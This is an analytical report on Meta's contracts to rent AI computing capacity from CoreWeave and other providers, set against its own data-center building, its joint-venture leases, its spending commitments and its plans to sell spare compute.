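Meta rents computing power from CoreWeave in addition to a much larger building program of its own. Spread evenly over its term, the September 2025 order costs Meta the equivalent of a little over 3% of its planned 2025 investment each year. Meta probably rents because it wanted more capacity in 2026 and 2027 than it could build in time. The CoreWeave contracts do less for another of Meta's stated aims, staying flexible about its later needs.

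### Building, leasing and renting

Meta has long built and owned data centers. In February 2026, for example, it broke ground on a one-gigawatt campus in Lebanon, Indiana, which it expected to cost more than $10 billion and to open in late 2027 or early 2028. Meta pays for such projects itself, with advertising profits and general borrowing. If its needs change, it can buy fewer chips, but it still has the building.

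Meta set up a joint venture in October 2025 for its largest campus, Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The venture plans to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and networking. Meta will lease the whole campus and must supply the chips.

The first lease term is only four years, with options to extend. Few investors would finance a campus this large on four years of rent, so Meta also guaranteed the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. To use invented figures, if the guaranteed value were $20 billion when Meta left and the campus were worth $14 billion, Meta would owe the venture the $6 billion difference, up to a cap.

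Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, explained the accounting in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Meta had recorded part of the construction cost as capital expenditure but would record none of the remaining cost that way. It would pay 20% of that remaining cost and report the payments as "other investing cash flows". In July 2026 Meta announced another venture, with the investment company BlackRock, for a one-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas.

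CoreWeave, by contrast, sells a finished service. Meta records what it pays for such services as an expense. Meta (2026) forecast that infrastructure costs, including third-party cloud spending and depreciation, would cause most of its expense growth in 2026.

| | Own: Lebanon, Indiana | Joint venture and lease: Louisiana | Rent: CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Meta | Meta | CoreWeave |
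| Who raises the money | Meta | Mostly Blue Owl's funds and their lenders for the campus; Meta for the chips | CoreWeave, partly by borrowing against Meta's orders |
| Time to first use | About two years from groundbreaking | Construction began in December 2024 and was due to continue through 2030 | Dates not public; some equipment for Meta was still to come in December 2026 |
| Length of commitment | The life of the assets | Four years at first, with a 16-year guarantee | To December 2031 and December 2032 |
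| Cost of leaving | Any loss on selling or idling the site | A capped payment if the campus has lost too much value | After a breach by Meta, the remaining fees less what CoreWeave recovers |
| Where the cost appears | Capital expenditure, then depreciation | Investing cash flows and rent; capital expenditure for the chips | Operating expense |

Meta's capital expenditure therefore leaves out most of the Louisiana construction and everything it pays CoreWeave. If Meta rented more and built less, its capital expenditure would fall even if Meta used the same amount of computing power.

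### CoreWeave's place in Meta's spending

When Meta signed the September 2025 order, it expected capital expenditure of $66 billion to $72 billion for the year. The order's average annual cost of $2.3 billion equals 3.2% to 3.5% of that. A month later, Meta raised the bottom of the range to $70 billion.

Meta's forecast for 2026 is about twice as high. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) gives the latest range, from October, as $135 billion to $145 billion. The September and March orders together average about $5.4 billion a year, or 3.7% to 4% of the new range. Meta's average yearly commitment to CoreWeave has more than doubled, but it has barely changed relative to Meta's forecast.

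The actual payments in 2026 have probably been much smaller. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported that Meta's third-quarter capital expenditure nearly doubled from $19.4 billion a year earlier. CoreWeave's customer figures suggest that Meta paid it less than $366 million in the same quarter, at most about 1% of Meta's capital expenditure.

These percentages indicate only scale, because CoreWeave's fees also cover electricity, staff, interest and CoreWeave's profit.

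Meta's quarterly filings report non-cancelable contracts separately from leases that have not yet begun. The March figures below come from *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in Meta's first-quarter filing, and the June figures come from Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026). For September, the contract figures come from Rijo's *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026), and the lease figures come from InternetUA's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (2026).

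| End of month, 2026 | Non-cancelable contracts | Leases not yet begun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $237.7 billion | $182.9 billion | $420.6 billion |
| June | $349.3 billion | About $279 billion | About $628 billion |
| September | $454.5 billion | $355.7 billion | $810.2 billion |

Press reports put the September total at about $825 billion. The difference matches another item in the filing, Meta's commitment to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years. Meta will owe less if the provider sells that capacity to other customers.

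In the March note, Meta described its contracts as mostly for third-party cloud capacity, servers, networks, data centers and consumer hardware, but gave no separate figure for cloud capacity. At face value, the two CoreWeave orders would make up about 8% of the September contracts. The true share may be lower, because Meta has already paid for some of the service and the value of the September 2025 order is a maximum. According to 凤凰网's *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (2026), when a contract's amount varies, Meta counts only the minimum it can determine.

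The payments Meta's contracts require in 2027 have also risen, to about $121.4 billion from $81.7 billion three months earlier, as 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026) reported. Adding this sum to Meta's future capital expenditure would count some spending twice, because the contracts include servers that Meta will record as capital expenditure when they arrive.

### Meta's other suppliers

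CoreWeave is one of several companies from which Meta has ordered computing capacity since mid-2025:

| Supplier | Date | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | August 2025 | More than $10 billion over six years | Press reports |
| CoreWeave | September 2025 | Up to about $14.2 billion | Filing |
| Oracle | September–October 2025 | About $20 billion | Press reports; Oracle confirmed Meta as a customer |
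| Nebius | November 2025 | About $3 billion over five years | Company announcement |
| Nebius | March 2026 | $12 billion, plus up to $15 billion | Company announcement |
| CoreWeave | March 2026 | About $21 billion | Filing |
| Crusoe | June 2026 | About 1.6 gigawatts | Press report |

Nebius is a neocloud based in Amsterdam. Under its March 2026 agreement, Meta reserves $12 billion of capacity and must also buy up to $15 billion of other capacity that Nebius does not sell to others. This second commitment is very likely the $14.7 billion item in Meta's filing, although reports on the filing do not name the provider. The agreement helps Nebius finance new data centers, and Meta may never use some of the capacity.

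CoreWeave has the largest total in dollars, at about $35 billion, but the Crusoe deal could be bigger. At the prices CoreWeave gave in November 2026, its two Meta orders would cover roughly 215 to 270 megawatts. Crusoe's 1.6 gigawatts is roughly six to seven times as much power. The Crusoe deal isn't necessarily worth six times as much, because a supplier that provides only buildings and electricity charges far less per megawatt than one that also provides the chips.

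Excluding Crusoe and the conditional part of the Nebius deal, these contracts total about $80 billion, less than a fifth of Meta's non-cancelable contracts in September 2026. The rest includes servers, electricity, consumer hardware and perhaps unannounced cloud deals.

### Meta's reasons for renting

On Meta's October 2025 earnings call, Li said that the company's computing needs had grown well beyond what it had expected three months earlier, and that it would meet them both by building and by "contracting with third party cloud providers". Zuckerberg added that Meta was running its apps and advertising business in a "compute-starved state". Li did not mention CoreWeave on that call or on the July 2026 call, so it is an inference that her general reasons apply to it.

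Speed is the reason for renting that best fits Li's remarks in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). She said that Meta was trying to get as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027, and that near-term capacity was generally worth more than long-term capacity. A campus that Meta started in early 2026 would add little before 2028. A neocloud that already has powered buildings and chips on order can deliver sooner. Nebius, for instance, planned to install the capacity for its first Meta contract within about three months, and said it would have sold Meta more if more had been available.

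CoreWeave seems to have been slower, since much of the capacity Meta ordered in September 2025 was probably not in service a year later. Renting may still have been faster than building a new campus.

A shortage of power may be another reason to rent, though Li did not give it as one. She spoke more broadly of limits on building capacity and the need to expand supply chains. Renting gives Meta access to sites where a supplier has already secured electricity. It doesn't remove the shortage, because CoreWeave has to compete for the same power and chips. The published agreement also excuses delays caused by a regional power shortage.

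The argument that renting provides flexibility is weaker. Li said that for 2028 and beyond, Meta wanted to secure land and power first and decide about chips later. The CoreWeave orders instead commit Meta to particular chips until 2031 and 2032, with no right to cancel at will. The option in the September 2025 order gave Meta flexibility, but once Meta used such an option in March 2026, the extra capacity became a commitment too.

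Renting also does little to protect Meta from chips going out of date. CoreWeave keeps the used chips when the contract ends, but the contract may last about five years. Since January 2025, Meta has spread the cost of most of its own servers over 5.5 years, so a five-year renter pays for most of a server's useful life.

Meta may also have rented to conserve cash, though this too is an inference. Renting spares it from buying the chips up front. Its free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital expenditure, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026 and minus $2.12 billion in the third. Conserving cash would therefore have mattered more for the March 2026 order than for the September 2025 one.

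Meta could probably have financed the same chips more cheaply by borrowing directly, however, if it could have installed them just as quickly. Investors expected a higher yield on CoreWeave's latest Meta-linked loan than on Meta's own notes. The difference comes to $50 million to $72 million a year before repayments, and CoreWeave has to recover its costs from its customers.

On Meta's July 2026 call, the JP Morgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked why Meta was buying computing power from others while considering offers for its own. He suggested that the purchases might be a stopgap, or that different chips might suit different work. Zuckerberg replied that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", without choosing between these explanations.

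### Meta's plan to sell computing power

Anmuth's question followed news reports in July 2026 that Meta planned to sell spare computing power. Zuckerberg had already raised the idea in October 2025, when he said that outsiders asked Meta for computing power almost every week and that Meta could sell it if it built too much. In a worse case, he said, Meta would have built a couple of years too early and would take losses while it grew into the capacity.

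By July 2026, Zuckerberg was presenting the sale of computing power as a business opportunity, saying Meta was getting many offers "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". He said it would be foolish to sell all of it for a short-term profit, because Meta expected higher margins from selling AI services that run on it. Li said selling computing power could help pay for new construction. Investors asked about a cloud business several times, but 凤凰网 reported that Zuckerberg gave no specific plan.

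In October Meta put more emphasis on selling AI services. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg announced the Meta Enterprise Platform, led by CJ Desai. He listed services that included access to Meta's models and a coding product, but not raw computing power. Meta's own need for computing power had also grown. More than 10 million people had set up its Muse personal agent in a month and a half, and Zuckerberg called the agent "very compute-intensive to run".

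Some investors may see the plan as a sign that Meta has ordered too much. Its contracts and unstarted leases nearly doubled in six months, and Zuckerberg said in October that it was hard to forecast how fast the new products would grow. According to 信報's *Meta未來支出承諾激增至8250億美元 股價瀉逾7%*, Meta's shares fell as much as 7.1% on October 22, after the company disclosed the larger commitments. The yearly cost of insuring $10 million of its debt for five years rose to a record of about $119,000. Meta had also reported disappointing profit and negative free cash flow the day before, so the commitments were not the only possible cause.

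If Meta had too much capacity, it could become a serious rival to CoreWeave. Meta can borrow more cheaply than CoreWeave, and it could accept low prices for machines that would otherwise stand idle. The clause that stops Meta from renting out CoreWeave's service would offer little protection, because Meta could move its own work onto CoreWeave's machines and sell the capacity this freed in its own data centers.

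On the more favorable view, the ability to sell makes large commitments safer. As long as demand exceeds supply, Meta can order enough computing power for its most optimistic forecast and sell what it doesn't need. The offers Zuckerberg described fit this view, although he didn't name the buyers or prices. Li's statement in July that Meta still lacked the computing power for profitable uses in its existing business also fits.

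The evidence so far favors this second view. Meta has kept ordering capacity, and CoreWeave's new contracts rose sharply in the quarter that began in July. But resale would protect Meta least if demand for AI fell generally, because Meta would have spare capacity just as other companies were trying to sell theirs.

Such a fall would affect CoreWeave differently. Meta would still be committed to its existing orders. CoreWeave would be in greater danger when it needed new orders, or when the Meta contracts ended in 2031 and 2032, because Meta could then stop buying from it and compete with it at lower prices.
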